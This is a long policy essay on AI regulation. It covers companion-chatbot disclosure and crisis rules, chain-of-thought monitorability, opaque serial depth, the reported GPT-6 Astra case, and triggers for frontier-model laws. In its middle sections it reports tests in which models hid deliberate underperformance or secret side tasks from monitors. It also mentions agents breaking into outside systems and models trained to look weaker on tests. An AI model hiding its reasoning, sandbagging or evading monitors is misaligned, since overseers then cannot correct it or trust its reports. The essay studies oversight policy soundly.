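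Senators favour regulating different chatbot features. The CHATBOT Act would require "family accounts" that let parents control how children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). A bill described in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) would prohibit romantic interactions with children. There is no federal definition of which products are covered until both chambers agree on a text.

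### What the products have to do

California requires a notice that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. New York requires the notice whether or not anyone is confused, at the start of an interaction but no more than once a day. Both states require a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm, which must include referring them to a crisis service.

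China's rules go further, requiring the provider to step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life appears to be at risk. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also describes a ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors, and a rule that children under 14 need parental consent to use other services of this kind. A Japanese translation of the full text, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), includes a duty to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, so a companion may not keep talking to hold the user's attention.

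New York's law on minors forbids twelve chatbot features. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is alive, flatter the child, or ask unprompted questions about the child's feelings. It also may not use personal or health information that the child gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me".

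The EU also requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with an exception for tools that only help with standard editing. Organisations must visibly label any deepfakes they publish. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to the European Commission (2026), systems on the market before August had until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks.

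### Voice devices and agents

A spoken notice does not persist as one on a screen can. The European Commission therefore recommends a spoken statement at the start of a voice conversation and, where appropriate, reminders in long ones. It does not accept a tone alone. Crisis referrals are harder to adapt to voice. A chatbot can display a phone number, but a smart speaker in a shared home has to read it aloud, perhaps within earshot of someone the user fears.

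When an agent works unattended for hours, a timed reminder reaches nobody. The EU guidelines handle this better than the companion laws. They call for an agent to identify itself to the person who instructed it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result, even if it is passing on another AI system's output. When it contacts other people, it should disclose that it is AI and whom it represents. Because a provider often cannot predict whom an agent will encounter, the guidelines recommend building in disclosure wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Notices at these steps give someone a chance to intervene, which a timed reminder may not.

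The state laws' crisis duties do not cover everyone an agent communicates with. A customer who mentions suicide in an email exchange with an agent is not clearly a "user" under either state's companion law, and a business agent would probably be exempt anyway.

The EU's disclosure duty excludes exchanges between AI systems if the output is not meant to reach a person. When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, the two people may learn what happened only when their agents report back. Telling either agent that the other is AI would do little to prevent a bad deal. Machine-readable marks are easier to apply to these exchanges because the agents can read them. The guidelines also suggest digital credentials that an agent could use to prove whom it represents.

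The EU rule covers products that start conversations themselves, because an interaction does not have to begin with a human. New York's 2025 law defines a companion partly by its unprompted emotional questions, so a developer can avoid the law by having the product wait for the user to raise emotional subjects.

California requires a crisis referral when the user "expresses" suicidal thoughts. A wearable may detect distress from the pulse of someone who hasn't expressed any. China's duty begins when the provider discovers the danger, which suits that device better. But as with other duties that depend on a company's knowledge, a company can avoid it by not looking for the danger.

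### A three-hour reminder on a wearable assistant

Suppose a woman in New York wears an AI assistant from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. It listens all day, remembers what she tells it and sometimes asks how she is feeling. They have 40 short exchanges, totaling 20 minutes. The device meets all three conditions of the 2025 law, so it must remind her at least every three hours during "continuing" interactions that it is not human. The law does not define "continuing", and the number of reminders depends heavily on how the word is interpreted.

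| What counts towards the three hours | Reminders |
|---|---|
| All the time the device is on | Five, at 10 a.m. and 1, 4, 7 and 10 p.m. |
| The length of a single exchange | None |
| A session that ends after 30 minutes of silence | Five if her exchanges are evenly spaced, about 24 minutes apart; possibly none if they cluster around meals |
| Total talking time, carried over from day to day | One every nine days |

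Counting all the time the device is on would interrupt people who hardly use it, perhaps while they are driving or in a meeting. Counting each exchange separately would miss someone who confides in the device all evening with short pauses. Total talking time comes closest to measuring heavy use, but it is hard to fit to the law's wording.

The form of the reminder is also uncertain. New York allows a notice "either verbally or in writing", so the company might send it to the user's phone. But the law also requires the notice to be "clear and conspicuous", which it hardly is if the phone is in her bag.

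Other jurisdictions would treat the same device differently. California would require timed reminders only if the company knew she was a minor, and the reminders would also have to suggest a break, even though the device had been silent for two hours. California's exemption for speakers would not apply, because this device maintains a relationship with her. In China, if wearing the device counts as continuous use, she would hear seven reminders about her usage time before 11 p.m. The EU guidelines set no interval, but if the assistant answered a question from her friend, the friend would need a notice too.

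The rules can also favor opposite design choices. A company could reduce the reminders by ending sessions often, which would reset the three-hour clock. But if the wearer were a child, New York's new law would then bar the device from using anything personal the child had said in an earlier session.

### What companion services changed

Several companies added reminders and limits before any law required them. In October 2024 Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, announced that it would notify users after an hour of continuous use and show a clearer disclaimer. The same week, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. It introduced parental controls in September, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company.

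Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025, shortly after Reuters reported that the company's internal guidelines had allowed "sensual" conversations with children. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

The biggest change came in late October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month and introduce age checks. California had enacted SB 243 two weeks earlier, but that law required neither step. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and it was facing lawsuits from several families. The day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. Litigation and publicity therefore probably mattered more than SB 243, although fear of stricter laws may have contributed.

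Companies' announcements of limits on chatbots are weak evidence of what children can actually do with them. Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a Chinese state-media commentary from April 2026, complained that companies had announced limits on open-ended chat for minors but often did not check identities, so teenagers could easily get around the limits.

Lawsuits affect design differently. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, according to Levy. These laws do not depend on a definition of a chatbot, so a company cannot avoid them by removing one feature. They also do not list features that would satisfy a court, which may explain why some companies withdrew a whole function. *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (Axios, 2026) suggests that rulings could set de facto standards. California's SB 243 combines chatbot rules with the threat of lawsuits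 by letting injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Researchers could isolate the effect of a law by comparing the same app in New York and in a state without such a law, before and after January 1, 2027. But if a company finds it easier to sell one version nationwide, it would change the app in both states, and the comparison would miss the effect.

### Do notices and reminders reduce harm?

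There is little direct evidence on whether disclosure notices work for chatbots, and their effect probably depends on the harm. Article 50 of the EU AI Act mainly targets deception, impersonation and fraud. A notice can keep someone from mistaking a sales bot for a person, but a fraudster will leave it out.

People who open a companion app usually know that it is AI, but they can still become attached to it. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Garcia's son had used a service whose chats displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up. These cases make it doubtful that ignorance is the main problem, though they do not prove that notices never help.

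Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied an online slot machine before and after the operator added a pop-up message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. With the message, about nine times as many players stopped at that point, but they were still only around 1% of those who saw it. A timed reminder in a chatbot might work better or worse, since talking to a chatbot differs from playing a slot machine.

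More frequent reminders may not help. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often. Character.AI chose an interval of one hour, China two, and New York and California three, which suggests that nobody knows which is best.

Reminders also don't change the features that keep people talking. An early version of SB 243, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The legislature dropped that provision and kept the three-hour reminder, but only for users known to be minors.

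Starting in July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their procedures. Companies will not have to report whether anyone contacted the service or was safer afterwards, so the data will not be enough to tell whether referrals work.

### Bounded assistants and gaps in the definitions

New York's law on minors could make a more restrained assistant the default. A company may offer the features the law forbids for minors only to users it has verified are adults, and a user's own claim is not enough. Unlike under American children's privacy law, a company gains nothing by not asking users' ages. It must either verify ages or give everyone in New York an assistant that does not flatter, claim feelings or build a relationship. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so a company with many young users has good reason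 to comply.

Some of the restrictions could make an assistant less safe. If a child mentioned self-harm on Monday, the twelve-hour limit, read literally, would prevent the assistant from taking that into account on Wednesday. The assistant would also have to ignore last week's warning about a nut allergy when suggesting a recipe.

The exemptions have a similar problem because they favor products that cannot respond. A game character falls outside California's law only if it cannot discuss mental health or self-harm. New York's new law exempts a research tool that cannot leave its topic. A child who confided in either product might get no useful answer, and the companion laws would not require a crisis referral.

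AI systems can also keep offering companionship outside the rules. New York's 2025 law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, even if many people use them as confidants. The light-truck category in American fuel-economy rules left a similar loophole. When someone runs a downloaded model at home, there may be no company to issue reminders. The EU applies Article 50 to free and open-source systems, but a user who controls the software can remove its notices.

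So far, the best evidence that companies are avoiding the rules comes from lobbying rather than redesign. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write exemptions for some of their key products into state rules. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined similar bills in six states. All except Georgia's had an exemption for web applications that could cover popular chatbots from companies such as Meta and Google. If such exemptions pass, these companies would not have to move risky functions into another product, because the law would not cover their existing ones.

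Some critics would prefer fewer restrictions of this kind. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and argues that many copy ineffective measures from social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, favours parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls would still have to cover the product a child uses. A teenager who finds the restricted assistant dull could switch to an adult's account or a service that ignores the law, and this would look like an improvement if success were measured by counting reminders on the original app.

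## Requiring reasoning that people can read

Some proposals concern a reasoning model's chain of thought, which users often see only as a summary. Developers run automated monitors, usually other language models, that read this text and flag signs that a model is about to cheat or cause harm. The monitors work only if the model writes its reasoning down, and today's models do so partly because of their architecture, the transformer. A rule protecting readable reasoning could therefore affect design more directly than a compute threshold does, because it might forbid some architectures altogether.

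### Why a transformer has to write things down

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use lower layers' results for earlier tokens, but not higher layers' results. At the top, the model picks the next token, which then enters at the bottom as new input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that this token is the only way for a result from a high layer to get back to a low one. Reasoning with too many consecutive steps for one trip through the stack therefore has to pass through the text.

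Models also write out reasoning when they could do the task without it. Monitors can use this reasoning too, but it is less dependable than reasoning a model has to write out, because further training could remove the habit. Necessary reasoning is usually readable, since pretraining teaches a model to use words roughly as people do, but long reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could make the wording drift from ordinary language until people can't read it.

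Several designs reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. In a looped transformer, which is said to have recurrent depth, the numbers go through some of the layers again before the model picks a token. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final numbers back in as input instead of picking a token. A model could also save such numbers in a memory and read them later. Researchers often call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

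### How far a model can go without writing

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform between one readable point and the next. It is a little like how many steps of a sum someone can do in their head before writing down a result. Suppose three models each have 60 layers and take 1,000 steps to solve a problem.

| Design | Layers passed through in total | Longest stretch without readable text |
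|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer that writes a token at each step | 60,000 | 60 |
| Looped transformer that uses its layers twice per token | 120,000 | 120 |
| Latent chain of thought that writes only the answer | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The first and third models' reasoning is equally long, but a monitor could check the first one's progress 1,000 times. Looping the layers twice makes a much smaller difference, though a developer could loop them many more times.

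Counting layers is imprecise because some do more than others. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead count simple operations, such as additions, that have to happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Formally, a model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so they calculate an upper limit on the depth.

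The limit is 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth, so making a standard model bigger adds fairly little room for unwritten reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used their software to calculate a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, compared with 11,268 for a dense model with a similar number of active parameters. Compute thresholds favour mixtures of experts, so the thresholds may accidentally help to keep reasoning readable.

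The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a test that a company could apply before training. In their version, text counts if the model learned what its tokens mean during pretraining, the developer has not added tokens without a human meaning, and the developer has not changed the model to treat tokens as some other kind of data. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

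L × (4 log₂ h + log₂ n + 17)

where L is the number of layers, h is the length of the list of numbers for each token, n is the number of tokens the model can take in at once, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, a list of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens, this comes to 5,160. Doubling the length of the list adds only 240 and doubling the room for text adds 60, but looping all the layers twice adds another 5,160. A thousand latent steps would bring the total to more than 5 million. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Sheffield and colleagues work, found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. (The two teams count operations differently, so nobody should compare this figure directly with those for Gemma.)

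Depth would make a convenient legal trigger, since a developer can calculate it in advance and an auditor can check it from the design. But it doesn't reflect most of what happens in post-training. For example, if reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's depth would stay the same.

### From voluntary advice to Astra

Korbak wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Jakub Pachocki. They asked developers to test how easily overseers can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They also asked any developer that released a model with an unmonitorable architecture to explain the decision in its system card, but they did not propose a ban.

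The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped to found, gave more specific advice in January. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommended that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal numbers mean. The advice applied only "all else equal", so developers could choose another design if it performed better.

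On September 1, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) attributes the claim to an anonymous source, who identified the technique as recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

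Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Pachocki also said OpenAI was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Two days after the first report, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could judge the model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

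| Claim about Astra | Who made it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information's anonymous source | Pachocki did not deny it, but OpenAI did not confirm it when Hashim asked for details |
| Its depth is at most twice GPT-4's | Pachocki | Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's design |
| Its chain of thought is less monitorable than its predecessor's | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests support it |
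| A new architecture caused the decrease | Redwood Research considers it a possible major factor | The cause is unclear |

OpenAI addressed part of the last claim. It is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain why Astra is better at controlling what its chain of thought looks like. But it also found that this control increased along with the ability to solve problems without writing anything, and its statement about architecture does not cover that ability. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) treats the looped design as a rumour and questions whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning.

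The EU may know more than the public does, because the code of practice requires developers' reports to the AI Office to cover changes that materially affect systemic risk. The code's examples include a new architecture that markedly improves efficiency or capabilities, and a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that this turns the voluntary reporting that Pachocki and his co-authors requested into a filing with a regulator.

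This duty applies only to developers that sign the code, which include OpenAI. The examples are not a fixed list of required disclosures, and developers do not have to publish the full report. The code does not forbid latent-reasoning designs, but developers still have to justify the remaining risk.

### What the written reasoning reveals

In OpenAI's main tests, one model carries out a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. One monitor reads only the chain of thought, another sees only actions and final answers, and a third sees everything. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than the one that saw only actions and final answers. Astra's chain of thought was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost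 nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

Other tests measured whether a model could keep information out of its reasoning, or manage without any.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model obeyed an instruction about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lower case | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| How hard a maths problem it could solve without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
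| How often a monitor reading only the reasoning noticed deliberate underperformance that the model had instructions to hide | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The first row covers chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The second row's figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, and the third row's come from a test with 400 multiple-choice questions. These tests measure what a model can do when instructed to, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But the results make safety arguments much weaker if they depend on a model being unable to hide its reasoning.

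The case for reading the chain of thought is stronger on harder tasks. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve a maths problem while doing a programming job. The problems normally took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and a monitor that saw everything caught it every time. This suggests that Astra cannot yet hide reasoning that it needs to write down. However, the monitor was looking for unrelated mathematics, and a real overseer may not know what to look for. In a separate test of sabotage inside a copy of OpenAI's systems, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions missed almost nothing.

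An architecture rule would address only part of this problem. The rate in the first row had already risen from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 to 16.1% for Sol before the reports about recurrent depth. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes an essay in which Pachocki writes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". If standard transformers also get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, a ban on looping would slow this decline but not stop it.

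### The price of keeping it

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. The size of this tax is uncertain, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of Astra with an otherwise identical model that lacks the reported technique.

The potential savings come from two sources. A model that runs 60 layers twice does about as much arithmetic per token as one with 120 layers, but stores only half as many weights for those layers. Hashim describes the commercial attraction as getting more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. A latent-reasoning model may also write fewer tokens. Suppose a standard model writes 5,000 tokens to answer a hard question, while a latent design writes 1,000 but uses twice as much computation for each. The latent design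 then needs 60% less computation. At that rate, a company that spends $5 billion a year running the standard model would save $3 billion by switching.

These numbers are invented, and the true saving may be much smaller. Readable reasoning also has commercial value, because engineers use it to find faulty tests and explain mistakes. But if the saving were anywhere near this size, California's fines would not persuade a developer to give it up. If only one company keeps the readable design, it may also lose customers to its rivals. Delaney and colleagues therefore see this as a coordination problem, in which every developer might prefer to keep its models monitorable as long as the others do too.

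### Four possible policies

| Policy | What it asks of a developer | Pressure on design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report the model's depth and monitoring results, with outside checks | Weak, mostly through publicity | A company can disclose a worrying design and still use it |
| Ban on latent-reasoning designs | Avoid certain architectures or stay below a maximum depth | Strong | It may block a design that new tools could make safe |
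| Outcome test | Show that monitors can catch the model, whatever its design | Strong only if failing stops the model's use | The result comes after most of the money has gone |
| Government incentives | Keep models monitorable in return for a benefit | Depends on the benefit and the monitorability tax | The largest companies may gain more by refusing |

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes the disclosure option in detail. Companies would report the depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including models they use only internally. To protect trade secrets, they could state the depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. An outside evaluator could verify the figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture. Employees would also have a way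 to report false statements. Outside experts would regularly review evidence about monitorability, for example every six months, and run their own experiments.

Developers already disclose some test results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning looks, how faithfully it reflects what the model did, how often monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the chain of thought helps them. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of the three reported all four indicators, but each had been reported by at least one leading developer. Companies have therefore shown they can do most of what a requirement to publish the full set would involve.

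Governments could encourage monitorable models by favoring them in public contracts or by funding the computation that monitoring uses. In the invented example above, a contract worth $200 million a year would not make up for $3 billion in savings, but it could outweigh savings of only $100 million. Delaney and colleagues also recommend that governments start preparing ways to verify designs now, because voluntary agreements, national laws and international agreements would all need them.

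In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) give a legal reason to act. Writing after a year in which AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems, they argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. A readable record, if accurate, could help investigators work out how an agent came to do something, much as access to calls helps the police.

### Where a ban would draw the line

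A ban on looped transformers would be easy to state but would not closely match the danger. It would forbid a model that runs 60 layers twice and allow one with 120 separate layers, although both have about the same depth. Like the old headlamp rules, it would specify a mechanism rather than the result regulators cared about.

A maximum depth would treat those two models alike. Regulators could set the limit at 20,000 by Redwood Research's measure, slightly above the deepest open-weight reasoning model, and still exclude designs that reason for thousands of latent steps. But Redwood Research admits that its measure overstates the concern about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose high depth comes from long sequences of very small computations. The measure can also miss a group of agents' switch from exchanging text to exchanging internal numbers, if each agent already has a high depth.

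Developers could also work around a depth limit by training a model to do more within the permitted depth or rewarding it for writing less. Both could reduce the reasoning visible to a monitor without changing the measured depth. If the limit became burdensome, products might cluster just below it, as Japanese cars did at the weight steps.

### Banning the design or testing the result

An outcome test would not prescribe an architecture. In one version that safety researchers have discussed, a company could use a model internally only if the model failed to carry out difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor noticing, even after evaluators had tried hard to help it succeed. The monitor could read the chain of thought, interpret the model's internal numbers, or use any other method the company relies on in practice. A latent-reasoning model could pass if the company had good enough monitoring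 tools, while a standard transformer could fail because its written reasoning was misleading. Pachocki's later proposal to tie limits on pretraining loss to progress in monitoring follows a similar logic.

Supporters of a ban doubt that a company would accept a bad test result. By the time evaluators can test a frontier model, the company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and promised it to customers. The result will rarely be clear-cut, because it depends on how hard the evaluators tried and how closely the tasks resemble real work. Managers would have good reason to dispute the method, or to settle for a little extra fine-tuning when the model needed to be retrained with a different architecture. The same dispute would recur with each new model. A company can settle a dispute about architecture before it pays for the computation.

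A new design might at first be no better at unwritten reasoning than a standard transformer, but improve faster with each generation. Tests would show the difference only after several models, by which time the company would have committed its software, chips and staff to the design. Tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that evaluators think of, while people reading a chain of thought sometimes notice problems that nobody was looking for.

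Others reply that a company is more likely to give up a design because of evidence of harm than because of a prediction of it. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it does not state the limit in its system card. A binding outcome test would at least force a company to set a numerical limit before it saw the result.

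The best argument against a ban is that it could lock in an oversight method that is already becoming less useful. Even a standard transformer does much of its computation inside each pass, where it never appears in the text, and Astra's maths results suggest that this hidden computation can grow quickly. Overseers will therefore need ways to read internal states whether or not models keep a readable chain of thought. If the law treated written reasoning as the approved form of oversight, companies might invest less in the alternatives, and interpretability researchers would have fewer capable latent-reasoning models to study. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar concern about training that directly rewards good reasoning steps. Such training might make models safer but make the text a less faithful record of their reasoning, so a firm commitment to today's chain of thought could rule out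 a worthwhile trade-off.

A temporary ban might instead give interpretability time to catch up, especially if it exempted small research models. Whether to impose one depends largely on how soon interpretability tools could replace written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum judged in January that they were not yet good enough, and OpenAI was still investigating alternatives when it released Astra. That favours some restriction for now on very deep latent reasoning, where the most information would be lost. The case for restricting a modest amount of looping is much weaker, because it may add no more depth than adding ordinary layers would.

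Some supporters of a ban would combine it with an outcome test. The depth limit would apply before training and exclude the designs that are hardest to inspect, while the test would catch models that stayed within the limit but whose reasoning was still too hidden. A developer would then have to show that reading a model's text helps people catch its misbehavior, even if the model is a transformer that writes out its reasoning.

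## Writing rules that outlast an architecture

A limit on unreadable reasoning would address one feature of new AI designs, and developers will keep inventing others. Lawmakers who want a rule to last can tie it to what a model can do or to the company that makes it. They can also let officials revise the rule, or require developers to show that their designs are safe. Each option would still influence design.

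To compare them, suppose a developer trains a model using 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is as capable as the best on the market and does most of its reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3, the training run would cost about $120 million.

Several federal bills could apply to such a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able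 to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

| Rule | Does it cover the test model? | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, because the model is above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce its risks. A developer that signed the code of practice must also explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable |
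| California, New York and Illinois laws | No, because it is 20% below 10^26 | Nothing for this model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No, for the same reason | Nothing for this model |
| MONITOR Act | If it counts as an advanced model | Get approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | If it counts as a frontier model | Meet government safety standards and let government staff test it before internal or outside use |
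| AI Kill Switch Act | If it counts as one of the most powerful systems | Keep the ability to shut it down |

Among the laws already passed, only the EU's covers the model, and it does not forbid latent reasoning. The Kill Switch Act specifies a result rather than a design, but it would probably discourage developers from publishing model weights, because they cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

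### Triggers based on what a model can do

With a capability trigger, a regulator chooses a set of tests and a score, and the rule applies to any model that reaches that score, so the test model's training compute would not matter. An early version of California's SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a simpler form of this. It covered models above the compute threshold and any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one of those. The second part, which legislators removed by the summer of 2024, would have covered the test model without requiring anyone to define a dangerous capability.

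*RTFB*, by thezvi, describes a draft bill that would have sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Developers would have had to check medium-concern systems every month for new capabilities, and high-concern systems would have needed a permit.

The main difficulty is measurement. In a critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control, self-improvement or even the ability to help with biological and chemical weapons. Under the framework, a government centre would develop the tests later, together with the companies whose models it would test.

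Capability triggers can also discourage testing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that if a dangerous capability brings a model under the law, its developer has a reason not to look for such capabilities. The paper adds that dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. The developer of the test model might not learn that the rule applied until it had spent the $120 million.

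Regulators could reduce the first problem by requiring tests of every model above a low compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, and treating any untested model as having reached the score. The heavier duties would then depend on the test results, with compute used only to determine who has to test. This would cover the test model, but developers would still have a reason to make their models look weaker on the chosen tests.

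Some of the pressure would be useful. A developer could stay below a biology threshold by removing dangerous material from the training data, which would make the model safer. But the developer could also train the model to refuse the test questions while leaving the knowledge in place. The regulator would need tests that distinguish between the two, such as briefly retraining the model to see whether the knowledge returns.

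### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem of defining dangerous models by regulating large developers. Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale, and Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the paper. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They describe the figure as illustrative. American law already regulates many banks and insurers at the company level, partly because financial products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the company can make a safe product risky.

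This would remove most of the incentive to redesign a model. A covered company would gain nothing by trimming a training run, distilling a larger model or dividing a product among several small ones, because the law would apply to all its work. The law would also cover dangers that do not come from a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's security or a foreign government stealing a training method.

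Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider what happens when AI does the research. Suppose a company uses a model above the compute threshold to invent a more efficient architecture, then uses that architecture to train a new model below the threshold. A law based on compute would have to specify whether the new model inherits its predecessor's status, and what happens if the new model invents yet another architecture. A law based on the company would need neither rule.

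Their sample law would cover the test model if it were built by a company that spends $1.2 billion a year on research, but not by one that spends $400 million, even though the smaller company could afford the training run three times over. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this weakness. They say that if very dangerous capabilities spread to smaller developers, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they have no very good answer for the rest.

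They don't specify the duties but suggest that a covered company could report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, including a decision to use a new form of training or algorithmic design. A switch to latent reasoning would probably qualify, so the regulator could hear about it before the model was finished.

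Companies might try to avoid the rules by dividing their research spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Companies might also, more subtly, relabel research as ordinary product development. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition also partly describes present technology, since it mentions training "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" on large datasets. As with self-supervision in the EU's definition, this is only an example, so a company using another method could still be covered.

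### Combining triggers

The state laws already combine a compute threshold with a revenue test, and the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds a third measure, spending on AI development. A company that has trained a model above the compute threshold is a "large frontier developer" if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is a "very large frontier developer" if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large ones also face an independent assessment of whether their safety measures are adequate.

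The bill combines the figures of affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by using subsidiaries. But it counts spending on security and evaluation as AI development, so a company just under the $1 billion threshold could stay below it by testing its models less. Excluding that spending would remove the incentive, though companies might then try to label other work as evaluation.

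A law is easier to escape if it joins its triggers with "and" rather than "or". The 2022 chip rule joined its two limits with "and", so Nvidia only had to slow the link. An AI law that applies only to developers that both use 10^26 operations and spend heavily has the same weakness, because an efficient developer can escape by using less compute. If either trigger were enough, a developer spending $1.2 billion a year could not escape by making training more efficient. But such a law would also cover some companies whose models are not dangerous.

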